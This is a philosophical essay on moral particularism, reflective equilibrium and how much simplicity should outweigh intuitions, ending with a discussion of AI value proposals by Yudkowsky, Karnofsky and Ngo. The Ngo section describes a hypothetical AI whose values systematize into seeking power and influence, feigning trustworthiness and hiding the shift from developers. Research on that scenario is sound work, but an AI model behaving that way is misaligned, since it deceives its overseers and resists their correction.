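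Her complaint is fair, but giving up principles would not answer it. Two people could each make thousands of particular judgments consistent and still disagree about the surgeon in Transplant. Without principles, they might find it harder to discover why. Huemer and Chappell at least know that they disagree about how much to trust general convictions, because each has said which general claims he accepts.

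### Bias and inconsistency

Critics of particularism worry that without principles, people can always find some way in which their own case is different. Someone who condemns lying may decide that unusual circumstances make her own lie an exception. Defenders of principles recommend that people adopt a rule before they have anything to gain from breaking it. Stating the rule publicly also helps, since adding a convenient exception later would look like a lack of commitment. The psychologist George Ainslie found that public resolutions can help people stop smoking, because they counter the thought that one more cigarette makes no difference.

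Dancy answers that the remedy for bad judgment is better judgment. Someone tempted to excuse herself should look again, as hard as she can, at whether her reasons really differ from other people's. He concedes that this can fail, but so can appealing to a principle. The advice is hard to follow for someone whose bias affects what she sees. But principles can distort judgment too. Dancy describes people who refuse to make an obviously correct decision because they cannot reconcile it with an earlier one.

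According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the research comparing rules with expert judgment in other fields finds that the rules do better. But researchers in those fields can usually compare a prediction with what happens, and there is no similar way to check a verdict on the surgeon. A fixed rule would at least give the same answer whenever the facts were the same. People still have to choose the rule, though, and the order in which philosophers saw a series of cases affected which principles they endorsed.

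Dancy replies to the charge of inconsistency that logic does not require a feature to count the same way everywhere, and that insisting on this would assume that particularism is false. He is right, but critics can still make the stronger demand that we treat like cases alike. All sides agree that two cases deserve different verdicts only if they differ in a relevant way. They disagree about how much the judge must be able to say about the difference. A defender of principles may ask for a principle that covers it, while a particularist may ask only for a reason. Someone who condemns the surgeon but excuses her own brother for the same operation would have to offer such a reason, so a particularist can criticize her without appealing to a principle.

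Many of these worries concern people who are biased, hurried or hard for others to predict. Chappell's review distinguishes the claim that an archangel might do best without principles from the much stronger claim that ordinary people might. Ordinary people have to stop weighing considerations at some point, and a thought like "that would be murder" lets them stop. An idealized thinker has unlimited time and makes no errors of reasoning, so she has much less need for the discipline of principles. But idealization also weakens one of the particularist's defenses, because she could state a finite pattern that is too long for ordinary people to state.

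### Reflective equilibrium without principles

Reflective equilibrium normally requires principles, because it is defined as agreement between principles and judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why principles in general should be exempt from revision when any particular principle can be rejected. François Schroeter offers an alternative that does not require a person to be trying to build a theory. He calls it *maieutic reflection*, from the Greek word for midwifery, Socrates' metaphor for drawing out other people's ideas. A person turns her vague moral hunches into explicit beliefs, which she may then endorse, or revise in part if she finds that they conflict.

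The definition of equilibrium in the index of Rawls's *Political Liberalism* also leaves out principles. Under it, equilibrium is reached when "judgments at all levels of generality are in line on due reflection." A utilitarian could satisfy this with one very general judgment and the verdicts that follow from it, and a particularist could satisfy it with many specific judgments. Both would still have to consider rival principles, arguments and background theories, so a particularist could not ignore Singer's debunking argument or Harsanyi's theorem.

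The definition does not explain when judgments are "in line." Consistency is not enough, because the common verdicts on the trolley cases are consistent before any reflection. On the account in an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some beliefs must also support others or best explain them. Principles usually provide much of this support and explanation. A particularist has to rely on comparisons between cases, where seeing how a feature matters in one case suggests how it might matter in another.

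Suppose a particularist thinks the surgeon may not operate in Transplant because the young man has refused. In Switch, the man on the side track would presumably refuse too, yet she thinks the bystander may divert the trolley. She can accept that refusal matters more in one case than in the other, but she still needs a difference that explains it. Perhaps refusal matters more when the plan uses the person's body. The plan in Switch does not, since diverting the trolley would work just as well if the side track were empty. On the looping track, however, the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If she still approves of diverting it, she has to look for another difference or change her mind.

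A particularist's reflection could lead her back to principles. If a few differences explain her verdicts across many cases, she can state those differences as hedged principles, and refusing to do so would only hide what she has learned. If almost every comparison requires a new explanation, she will have many judgments that support one another only within small groups of similar cases. Holism is compatible with either result, so she cannot know in advance that idealized reflection would leave her without a system.

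Schroeter also thinks that maieutic reflection can be valuable even if it never reaches a stable resting point. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to improve her present views. But someone who wants to defer to her idealized self may have no final verdict to defer to if each new comparison could change her verdict on the surgeon.

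## Is the preference for theoretical virtues itself a moral commitment?

A particularist and a utilitarian could agree on every fact about Transplant, make no mistakes in logic, and still disagree about whether a good moral view has to be systematic. Anyone who specifies idealized reflection has to take a position on this by deciding how much simplicity and scope count in a theory's favor and how much overturning firm intuitions counts against it. In the formal model, changing these weights could change which theory came out best even when the starting beliefs stayed the same. So a critic can object that giving simplicity a large weight assumes part of the moral conclusion.

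McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, gives the example of a method that trusts plausible general principles more than judgments about cases, especially outlandish cases. Such a method makes standard forms of consequentialism much easier to defend and Kamm's complex deontological principles much harder to defend. Consequentialists who give intuitions a small role therefore need an independent reason for doing so. Without one, as Tedesco points out, they beg the question against someone like Hooker, who gives intuitions a larger role. Defenders of intuitions also beg the question if they offer no reason for trusting them.

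However, a standard can affect moral conclusions without being a moral commitment. Doctors who insist on randomized trials will prescribe different drugs, but their insistence is a view about evidence, not about who deserves treatment. The preference for simplicity would be a moral commitment if the only good reasons for it were moral. If preferring a single principle were a basic moral commitment, monists would have a problem, because someone who held it along with the principle of utility would have two basic commitments, unless she could derive the preference from utility.

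### The case for neutrality

People use the same standards outside ethics. Detectives and historians prefer explanations that cover all the evidence without special assumptions, which suggests that this preference is not itself a moral commitment. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers a more exact version of this argument. We could find out which balance between simplicity and intuition works best in subjects where people can check their answers, such as physics and statistics, and then use that balance in ethics. This would set the balance without consulting anyone's moral views.

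Carlsmith replies that if there is no independent truth about value, it is unclear why standards that make physicists accurate should apply to ethics. Even if there is such a truth, the best balance differs between subjects, as Lange's point about the social sciences suggests. We would therefore need some view of what morality is like before deciding which subject to copy.

The theoretical virtues also restrain bias, because a demand for general principles makes it harder to add convenient exceptions. But the restraint comes from having to apply the same principles to everyone, not from having few of them. Twenty fixed rules would restrain a person as well as one would. A simple principle, such as "always put my own country first," can also be biased.

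An idealized thinker would also need this restraint less than other people. McPherson uses chess to show that ideal and ordinary thinkers may need different methods. Someone with no limits on calculation could play perfectly by checking every possible sequence of moves, while an average player who tried this would do worse than usual.

### Rejecting system without a logical error

Suppose a woman looks after her aging father and keeps the mourning customs of the village where she grew up. She values both for their own sake, not as ways of promoting well-being or some other general good. A systematizer tells her that her commitments are unconnected and that a single theory could explain what is good about both. She answers that she does not need them to be connected. She has not contradicted herself, and she can treat like cases alike by accepting that other people may favor their own parents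 and keep their own customs.

The systematizer might add that the woman would have valued different customs if she had grown up somewhere else. Carlsmith discusses a test of this kind, on which we should distrust an influence that could have persuaded us of anything. He notes that ordinary attachments to a family or hometown partly fail this test, since a different upbringing would have produced different ones. The woman can admit this without embarrassment, because she never claimed that her village's customs were better than other people's.

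She would have a weaker case if she demanded that everyone keep those customs. McPherson suggests that moral theory is a shared project whose methods need not satisfy every participant, just as scientists may ignore cranks whose views are consistent. Others could fairly ask her for reasons that they can share and that do not depend on where she was born, but those reasons need not come from a single principle.

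Showing that the woman makes no logical error also does little to defend her. McPherson describes a character called Hapless, who believes that suffering on a future Tuesday does not matter. Hapless is consistent, and she is unmoved when people tell her the distinction is arbitrary. If they are still right to criticize her, some standards beyond logic apply even to people who reject them. But Hapless can't say what is special about Tuesdays, whereas the woman can say a great deal about why her father matters to her. The criticism of Hapless supports demanding some reason for each distinction, and Rossians and particularists can accept that demand without preferring theories with few principles.

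### How the answer depends on metaethics

McPherson argues that philosophers can make progress on method only by asking what moral thought is about and what moral inquiry is for. It matters, for example, whether the subject matter of ethics is more like that of mathematics, sociology or wine-tasting. Mathematicians derive a great deal from a few axioms, which we don't expect wine tasters to do.

If moral truths are independent of us, the right weights are whichever ones lead to the truth. A preference for simplicity then assumes that simple moral theories are more likely to be true. That assumption needs evidence, and someone who gets it wrong has made a mistake rather than expressed different values. But the assumption isn't neutral, because Rossians deny that morality has a simple structure.

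In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer rejects Rawls's comparison of moral theories to scientific ones, in which considered judgments serve as the data. Singer objects that scientists have to explain their observations and may not discard them without some account of what went wrong. A moral theory is supposed to tell us what we ought to do, and he thinks it could contradict all our intuitions and still be better than theories that match them. This helps utilitarians answer counterexamples, but if moral theories do not explain data, the scientific reasons for preferring simple explanations do not apply to them. Singer would then have to rely on the self-evidence of his starting points rather than their simplicity.

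Rawls often set aside the question of whether moral conceptions are correct. He used the term "moral theory" for the description of the moral conceptions that people hold, or would hold after reflection. Simplicity is a virtue of such a description, and an accurate description of someone with untidy values will be untidy. McPherson objects that most moral philosophers want to know what is right, and that Rawls only postpones that question.

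On other views, values depend on our attitudes. Carlsmith examines *idealizing subjectivism*, on which something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes toward it after some process of idealization. Her idealized attitudes make the thing valuable, rather than revealing a value it already had. Being systematic then matters only as far as she would endorse it after idealization. Someone troubled by unexplained differences in how she treats people has a reason to systematize, but the woman with the village customs may have none.

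Moral inquiry can also have practical goals. Some philosophers look for principles that people can justify to one another, or that would have good effects if people followed them. They have good reason to prefer short, clear principles, which are easier to teach and harder to bend. This reason is a moral one, so their preference for systematic theories is at least partly a moral commitment.

### Choosing an idealization procedure

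Subjectivists can't defend an idealization procedure by saying that it leads to the truth about value, because on their view the procedure determines what that truth is. They need some other way to choose a procedure.

They might look for a procedure that does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Carlsmith thinks the best candidate is to give the person full information. This corrects simple mistakes, such as when a man wants his new puppy to be happy but the puppy is an unconscious robot. But it does not resolve conflicts between the person's values or settle how much simplicity should count. If knowing some of the facts does not determine what she should value for its own sake, knowing all of them does not either.

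A fully informed mind might also be too strange to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something no human can understand. Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies. The enlarged self calls this preference a terrible mistake but cannot explain why. Carlsmith asks whether there is any fact about which of them is right, relative to him.

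The procedure could instead be the one a person endorses now. If she wants her values to form a system, idealization will systematize them. But she may be undecided about this too, and Carlsmith asks why her preferences about procedures should overrule her other values. Suppose she favors a procedure that gives simplicity a large weight, then learns that it would make her stop caring especially about her father. She could accept this or take it as a reason to distrust the procedure.

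Choosing the procedure she would endorse after idealization is no better, because almost any procedure can pass that test. Someone brainwashed into an obsession with paperclips could regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Similarly, she would probably approve of the weight a procedure gave to simplicity if it had turned her into a utilitarian, or to her intuitions if it had turned her into a Rossian.

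Carlsmith still thinks he can call some choices mistakes. Different idealization procedures might converge, and even if they do not, hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend his life eating bricks. But where his possible selves disagree, he thinks he has to choose which to trust, and that the choice partly creates his values. When a friend worried that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self.

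On this view, a person who gives great weight to systematicity is making a commitment of her own, not following a neutral standard. A subjectivist can consistently hold this, but it makes idealized reflection less useful for correcting mistakes. If a person may reject any idealized self whose values she dislikes, that self's verdict on the surgeon cannot show that her present verdict is wrong unless she has already decided to defer to that self.

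### Can reflective equilibrium settle its own standards?

Defenders of reflective equilibrium might hope to avoid choosing the weights in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mostly hold that reflection should determine what counts as justification, and even what counts as consistency. The weight given to simplicity would then be open to revision like everything else.

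This works up to a point. A person may discover that her preference for simplicity comes from years of enjoying elegant proofs, and may decide to give it less weight in ethics. But to judge whether a gain in simplicity is worth the loss of a conviction, she must already give some weight to both. Using the weights she is examining will tend to confirm them, and she needs a reason to use any others. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about the best voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure.

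Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, finds a similar circle in Goodman's work. Goodman claims that people already use reflective equilibrium to justify rules of inference. Millgram reads this as the outline of an argument for the method that itself relies on the method, since it supports reflective equilibrium by its fit with accepted practice. To complete the argument, Goodman would have had to document cases in which people used the method and found it reasonable. He never did, and Millgram doubts that the history of logic would support him, because logic so often overrules untrained judgment.

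A search for equilibrium can succeed without producing a system. Millgram imagines a political party that changes its platform to keep one faction from leaving, then changes it again to keep another. The platform may reach an equilibrium, but nobody should expect it to be coherent. A person could likewise stop revising once she has a set of compromises between her principles and her intuitions. She would need a further reason to seek more unity than that.

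### The charge of emptiness

Wide reflective equilibrium leaves everything open, including its own standards, so it may not amount to a method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Raz's complaint that it takes us "back to the usual philosophical argument" about which methods and theories are best. Singer calls the wide version close to vacuous and adds that it no longer excludes even its traditional opponent, foundationalism, which builds ethics on a starting point nobody can doubt. A person could reach wide equilibrium by giving up all her ordinary moral beliefs and keeping one axiom.

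This matters, McPherson explains, because one reason to want a method in ethics is to settle disputes such as whether principles deserve more trust than judgments about cases. In wide reflective equilibrium, a person has to consider all reasonable arguments, including those on both sides of that dispute. For example, McPherson thinks Greene's attempt to discredit deontological judgments fails but is reasonable enough that the person would have to consider it. If it convinced her, she would have to exclude some of the judgments she started from. So the method requires her to think about how much to trust those judgments, but it does not help her decide.

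The encyclopedia also reports Scanlon's reply. He accepts that the charge is "largely correct," because people can use seemingly rival methods within reflective equilibrium. But he denies that the method is empty, describing it as a level playing field where principles and judgments of every degree of generality compete for our acceptance. Nobody may declare in advance that one class of judgments is justified on some other basis, or leave out a class of considered judgments. The method therefore does not let a utilitarian begin by ignoring all verdicts about cases, or a defender of common sense begin by placing those verdicts beyond challenge.

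Scanlon is right that these conditions give the method some content, but they determine only which principles and verdicts may be considered, not how to weigh them against each other. Suppose someone considers both the principle of benevolence and the verdict that the surgeon may not operate. Scanlon's conditions require her to take both seriously, but they do not determine how much the simplicity of a theory based on benevolence should count against the verdict, so McPherson's objection still stands on that question.

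McPherson considers adding a requirement that people begin from reasonable judgments and revise them in reasonable ways. This would rule out Hapless's view about Tuesdays and the habit of another character, Joe, who responds to every conflict in his views on capital punishment by forming a new belief about the value of art. But almost everyone agrees that reflection should be reasonable. Utilitarians and Rossians disagree about what being reasonable involves, so the requirement would not settle their dispute.

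### Where fitting intuitions makes sense

Millgram thinks philosophers should use reflective equilibrium only where they can explain why it suits the subject. Linguistics is his clearest example. Linguists ask native speakers which sentences sound right, look for rules that fit most of the answers, and sometimes overrule a speaker. This method suits linguistics because people use a language to communicate and must be able to correct one another, so its rules can't differ too much from what its speakers accept.

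He gives a similar defense of Rawls's political theory. Political institutions are stable only if their citizens find them reasonable enough to cooperate, so it makes sense to look for principles that seem reasonable to those citizens. By contrast, the physicists who developed quantum electrodynamics did not try to match anyone's intuitions, because their theory had to fit facts that do not depend on what people find natural.

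Millgram thinks the method is unsuccessful in moral theory, but his test helps show what a defense of it would need. If morality is like language, a practice that people must share and teach, its rules must be learnable and not too far from what people find reasonable. This would give some weight to both simplicity and intuition, but it would not support a strong preference for simplicity. Linguists do not tell English speakers to say "goed" instead of "went" because the grammar would then have fewer exceptions. If moral truths are independent of us, though, a theory could be easy to learn and widely acceptable but still false.

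### Which commitments are optional?

Any procedure of reflection requires some minimal consistency and a willingness to change one's mind. If a person could accept both that the surgeon may operate and that he may not, a conflict between her principles and her verdicts would give her no reason to revise either. But she does not need to prefer one principle to several, since Rossians can find and correct mistakes in their views without that preference. She also does not need to prefer a theory that covers all of ethics or one that gives a verdict in every case.

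Someone can also become consistent by giving up a general claim. One of Carlsmith's characters, like most people, judges letting a child drown more harshly than failing to donate to save a distant one, but he also believes the two cases have no morally relevant difference. If he had to give something up, he would give up that belief and keep both verdicts.

Philosophers dispute even the status of consistency. McPherson reports Timothy Williamson's argument that appeals to logical relations such as consistency rely on evidence that philosophers can contest. McPherson then asks why the method may impose consistency on everyone but not overrule Hapless about Tuesdays. Carlsmith asks why consistency should eliminate a person's other values instead of competing with them, though he thinks there is more to say for giving it a special place. Part of the answer may be that consistency is a goal of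 reflection. A person can live with a conflict for years while she looks for the best way to resolve it, as long as she does not conclude that both sides are true.

The line is hardest to draw for standards that are stronger than consistency but weaker than a preference for one principle. Huemer counts the transitivity of "better than" among the most reliable intuitions, and McPherson suggests that someone who denied it before doing any theory would show a kind of moral idiocy. But Temkin came to question it through careful argument. Rawls's rule against judgments from people who stand to gain seems like an ordinary safeguard against bias, but McPherson points out that it would also require us to discount what oppressed people think about their own oppression.

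## How do proposals for giving AI systems idealized values handle the choice?

Someone who wants a powerful AI system to act on idealized human values has to decide, or build a process that will decide, how much simplicity should count against a firm intuition, a question that a philosopher can leave open. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it discusses what goal to give an AI far more capable than its programmers.

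### Agreement between people

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposes that an AI estimate the volition of humanity as a whole, which is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI should act only where the answers converge.

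By "coherence", Yudkowsky mainly means strong agreement between the extrapolated volitions of many people, whereas most moral philosophy uses the word for a property of one person's beliefs or preferences. Coherence increases when more people agree, and when those who agree feel more strongly or have a more settled philosophy. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might therefore block a weak, confused one held by 60 percent.

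He also describes three things that can weaken an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if she had one and complain if she did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now.

Yudkowsky's measures favor people with orderly views in some ways. Someone who accepts the principle that one should always save the most lives, but also condemns the surgeon in Transplant, is muddled on that question, so her opinion counts for less until she gives up one of the two. But the measures reward consistency and settled conviction, and someone who holds many principles can have both. A Rossian who has thought hard about her list of duties, for example, is no more muddled than a utilitarian.

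Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to heed an objection more readily than it acted on a wish. If our distant future selves greatly valued cheesecake for reasons we could not follow, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This caution would also make the AI less likely to remake the world to fit a surprising moral theory, even if most extrapolated people accepted it.

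He changed his mind about these rules while writing. He thought that if the AI began with a requirement to compromise, people might never agree on how to replace it with something better. He therefore moved the rules about agreement and influence out of the starting design, except where they would not get in the way. He said parts of the essay were already obsolete and warned that he might drop the whole idea within a year.

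### Fred's principle and Fred's decision

One of Yudkowsky's examples does set a principle against a particular judgment. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalization, and Fred's real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who does not hate. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition if Fred would keep this hope as he learned more and would be horrified by his decision once his hatred faded.

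The principle prevails here because Fred's decision rests on a motive he rejects, not because the principle is more general. The person who condemns the surgeon may have no such motive, and she may hope never to become someone who could approve of the operation. Her wish to be a better person would then be a reason to keep her verdict on the case.

Yudkowsky does not say how much simplicity should count when neither the theory nor the intuition rests on a mistake or an unwanted motive. He leaves that to the person, because a volition should include only the desires and traits she would want it to include. Under that rule, someone who wants her values to form a system will get one, and the woman who keeps her village's mourning customs can keep them. But the AI needs a starting point, and Yudkowsky notes that you cannot ask which definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser, because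 the question already uses the word. You can ask which definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, and then ask that improved self the same question. The first step still requires an account of thinking well, and if that account includes distrusting exceptions to general rules, it moves the person toward a system before she is asked whether she wants one.

He did not expect reflection to end in a single theory. He thought it "quite unlikely" that a grand unifying theory of morality exists, though he wanted a design that would find one if any open-minded person would have to accept it. He scorned programmers who propose to give an AI "Four Great Moral Principles." He imagined representing human values as a sum of separate components, U<sub>1</sub>(x) + U<sub>2</sub>(x) + … + U<sub>245</sub>(x). Ten commandments, he argued, would at best give the AI rough copies of the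 first ten. It would then completely disregard the other 235, for example by keeping people safe at the cost of their liberty.

This is a strong objection to a short list that programmers write in advance. It is weaker against the claim that people would systematize their own values on reflection, because those people would know about all 245 components and could decide that some mattered only as means to others. Yudkowsky allows for such large changes. He compares us to Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, and expects that even a very good future would horrify us in some way. He doubts that our horror should count as a veto. Yet he also considers appointing a *Last Judge*, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop the project. The judge would have to rely on present-day intuitions to tell moral growth from disaster.

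### Systemization as a pillar

Karnofsky (2022), in *Future-proof ethics*, favors systematic morality much more definitely. He was writing about how people should make moral decisions, but an AI developer who adopted his approach would have an explicit reason to give simplicity a large weight. He wants an ethics that will still look good after much moral progress, and he bases it on three ideas. *Systemization* means deriving moral views from a small set of principles that one deeply believes in. *Thin utilitarianism* requires consistent weights for comparing any two benefits or harms, and implies that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. *Sentientism* counts every being that can feel pleasure or suffering, including animals and perhaps some AI systems.

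Karnofsky argues that people who followed the intuitions of their time accepted slavery, wife-beating and the execution of homosexuals, and that we run the same risk if we rely on the intuitions our peers have taught us. He thinks intuitions go wrong when a belief is convenient or fashionable, when people mistake disgust for moral insight, and when a situation is too complicated to judge by feel. He says that someone who derives her views from a few intuitions can examine each one closely and choose those least likely to have been distorted. He adds that science has done well with small sets of principles, and that legal systems use written rules to limit the influence of a judge's mood and interests.

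Relying on a few principles makes it possible to examine each one closely, but it also concentrates the risk of error. Suppose a woman judges 100 cases separately, with a 20 percent chance of error in each. She will make about 20 mistakes. A man derives all 100 verdicts from one principle, which he has examined so well that it has only a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If a wrong principle would mislead him in half the cases, he will make 5 mistakes on average. But he has a 10 percent chance of making 50, while she has almost no chance of making that many if her errors are independent. These figures are invented, and prejudices that affect many of her judgments would make her errors less independent. The lower average may justify the risk for a private person, but avoiding the rare disaster matters more for an AI system with great power over the future.

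The historical mistakes also were not clearly errors of intuition about particular cases. Karnofsky lists among the distortions the belief that one's own race or sex is superior, which is a general claim from which people derived many verdicts. Today we recognize a lynching as monstrous without needing a theory, and we use judgments like that one to decide which past principles were mistaken.

Karnofsky's more specific evidence is the record of early utilitarians. Jeremy Bentham, who died in 1832, supported equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery, the decriminalization of homosexual acts and legal protection for animals. Karnofsky grants that this is far from conclusive, since it might reflect the kind of person utilitarianism attracts. Selection is also a problem, since we may remember Bentham and John Stuart Mill partly because their causes won. The utilitarian judge James Fitzjames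 Stephen, who attacked Mill's views on liberty and the equality of women, is much less famous.

He compromises between his own system and common sense, keeps personal rules against deceiving people and breaking his word, and uses utilitarianism mainly for questions such as where to donate. He says that his arguments do not show that the ends justify the means. So even someone who openly adopts systemization as a pillar probably does not change the verdict on the surgeon.

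### Progress or drift

Many readers objected that moral views simply change, and that people at any time will see the changes that led to their own views as progress. A random process can create this impression. Suppose a society's morality moves one unit at each step, in a direction unrelated to the earlier steps. After 10,000 steps, it will typically be √10,000, or 100, units from where it began. With 2,500 steps left, it will typically have been 50 units from its final position, and with 100 steps left, only 10. People living at the end will look back and see a steady approach to their own values, although the process had no direction.

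Karnofsky replied in a follow-up, *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, that by progress he means changes the reader considers improvements, not just any changes that occur. The reader may consider them improvements because they come closer to an objective truth or because they result from better knowledge and reasoning. Karnofsky calls himself a "moral quasi-realist," who does not think morality is objective but cares what he would think of his present choices if he had learned and reflected more. He expects most readers to see the growing acceptance of homosexuality as progress, and he has nothing to offer those who see it as a random change.

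This reply is a good defense of the idea of progress, because someone can consistently believe that a particular change was an improvement without trusting every future change. But it makes the case for systemization harder to complete. Karnofsky now needs to show that better knowledge and reasoning would lead people to a few principles, and he cannot do that by listing welcome reforms. A Rossian or a particularist can welcome all of those reforms and say that people learned to see what had always counted against persecution.

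### How an agent's values could become simpler

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both assume that someone decides how to idealize values. Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an AI system might simplify its values without anyone deciding that it should. In value systematization, as he defines it, an agent learns to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to how physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

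A scientist who simplifies her beliefs has to keep matching the data, whereas an agent that simplifies its values has to balance simplicity against *conservatism*, Ngo's term for preserving the values and goals it already has. Simplicity and conservatism correspond closely to systematicity and faithfulness in the formal model of reflective equilibrium. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. He thinks utilitarians start from much the same intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about welfare, which covers many of those intuitions but contradicts others. He adds that the theory appeals mostly to people who care about simplicity far more than conservatism. One reader thought that even this was too generous to utilitarianism, because a theory that loses so much of what people value has only attempted to systematize it.

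Ngo expects an AI system to begin with a mixture of values that training happened to reward. Some, such as honesty and obedience, would be values its users approve of. Others, such as curiosity or gaining access to more tools, would have users' approval only in some settings. Still others, such as appearing trustworthy when the system is not, would be values nobody wants but people reward by mistake. He expects the system's behavior to be mostly acceptable at this stage, since seizing power, for example, would conflict with many of these values at once.

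The danger comes if the system then finds a simpler value that covers several of the old ones. Curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources could become special cases of gaining power over the world. Connecting emotionally with people and appearing trustworthy could become special cases of gaining influence over them. An honest system might keep telling the truth, but only while that served its broader goal. Its behavior need not change at first, so developers could find the shift hard to detect. Ngo compares the system to a politician who promises to govern well and thinks seriously about what he wants from power only after winning the election.

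Systematization can also turn out well. Obedience and human morality might combine into doing what people would have wanted in some idealized setting, which is close to Yudkowsky's proposal. But the mechanism doesn't guarantee this result, because simple values aren't necessarily good.

Several features of training might push a system toward simpler values. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency because simple solutions generalize better to new tasks. Requiring a system to explain its intentions before acting might also lead it to favor ones that are quick to justify. But training changes a network in small steps, and developers may want a system with stable values. Ngo thinks early AI systems may be more conservative about their values than humans are, since they have less need to save space by simplifying. He therefore doubts the extreme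 scenario in which an AI ends up caring only about making some tiny, pointless pattern. He also describes an opposite process, *value concretization*, in which a broad value narrows. A system that valued resources in general could come to value only money, if money were the only resource it encountered in later training.

One reader asked why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would choose to care about W instead. If W only summarizes the other three, the agent can use it as a shortcut and check regularly that it still serves them. To replace them with W, the agent would need a preference for simplicity strong enough to override everything else it values. Ngo answered that the old values are often too vague to keep as they are. Someone with two conflicting duties may have no procedure for deciding between them, and may not know what counts as lying in an unusual case. A simpler value would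 settle such questions, so a capable agent has a reason to adopt one.

Ngo's answer explains why an agent would want to make its values more definite, but values can become more definite without becoming simpler. As another reader pointed out, a person can resolve a conflict between two rules by adding a rule for that situation, and chess experts often develop finer and finer exceptions as they improve. Ngo's reply works best for an agent that already dislikes long lists of exceptions. Whether AI systems will be like that is an open empirical question. Ngo agrees that the account is very speculative, and language models that give duty-based reasons before answering and outcome-based reasons afterward do not yet look like agents with one simple value.

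In the same discussion, Ngo wrote that neither fully systematizing human values nor fully conserving them is desirable. An agent that conserves all its values will have some that conflict or give no answer in many situations, while one that systematizes them all may lose most of what it cared about. He thinks finding the correct amount of systematization, if there is one, will require a theory of cognition and morality that nobody has yet.

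### Ways to set the balance

Developers could set the weights by deciding how much gain in simplicity justifies giving up a firm intuition. Other people could then inspect and criticize the choice. But there is no neutral way to choose the weights, and if the developers got them wrong, a system that protected its goals from change could keep the mistake forever. Ngo's account also suggests that if developers didn't choose, training would set a balance that nobody had examined.

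Another option is to run several procedures and compare the results. Yudkowsky would let programmers try more than one plausible definition of what humanity wants, as long as they search a small set, look only for agreement, and accept the first adequate result rather than looking for the best. They could vary how far to extrapolate and choose between two orders of the steps. If nothing produced agreement, the AI should conclude that humanity does not want anything in the relevant sense, and fail safely. If all the procedures condemned the surgeon, we could be more confident that the verdict did not depend on one arbitrary setting.

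The drawback is that someone has to choose the procedures and the test for comparing them. Searching for agreement could favor systematic theories, if people agreed more easily after reflection had removed their attachments to particular families, places and customs. Programmers could also keep trying until they got a result they liked. Yudkowsky suggests a limit of about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and he considers sixteen far too many.

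A design could also keep several moral views and give each a share of resources. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* considers lasting uncertainty between theories that maximize the good and theories on which a limited amount is enough. It proposes using a tiny portion of the universe to meet the less demanding theories' requirements and giving the rest to the maximizing ones. This works well when views compete only for resources, but not for someone who thinks that killing a patient for his organs is wrong everywhere, because she would still object to such killings in the utilitarians' region. If we respected her objection everywhere, the utilitarians would no longer control their share.

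Yudkowsky raises a further problem for a version in which the AI gives each individual what they would want. Somebody must first decide who counts as an individual and how far people may affect one another. An infant's extrapolated wishes might not include growing into the kind of adult its parents hope for. He argues that starting from everyone's wishes could still lead to separate control for individuals later, but starting with separate control would leave no way to revise the rules for everyone, so the programmers would have to get them right the first time.

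Yudkowsky prefers to leave as much as possible to later human reflection. He describes his design as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated volition could rewrite or abandon, and he hopes it would give people time to grow up and make their own decisions. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* describes researchers who often say that it should not matter who does this job, because anyone who does it correctly should reach the same result. If they are right, nobody needs to settle the dispute between theories and intuitions beforehand.

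Much of the evidence about reflection counts against that assumption. In simulations of reflective equilibrium, different starting commitments often led to different end points, and sometimes even one person had two equally good ones. Yudkowsky allows that different starting designs may lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, and he is willing to accept this if all the outcomes are good places to live. But people who disagree about the surgeon may also disagree about which outcomes are good. Postponing the choice also requires deciding in advance which later changes of mind to treat as reflection and which as manipulation or drift. Someone who gives great weight to having a systematic theory may draw that line differently from someone who trusts her verdicts about cases.
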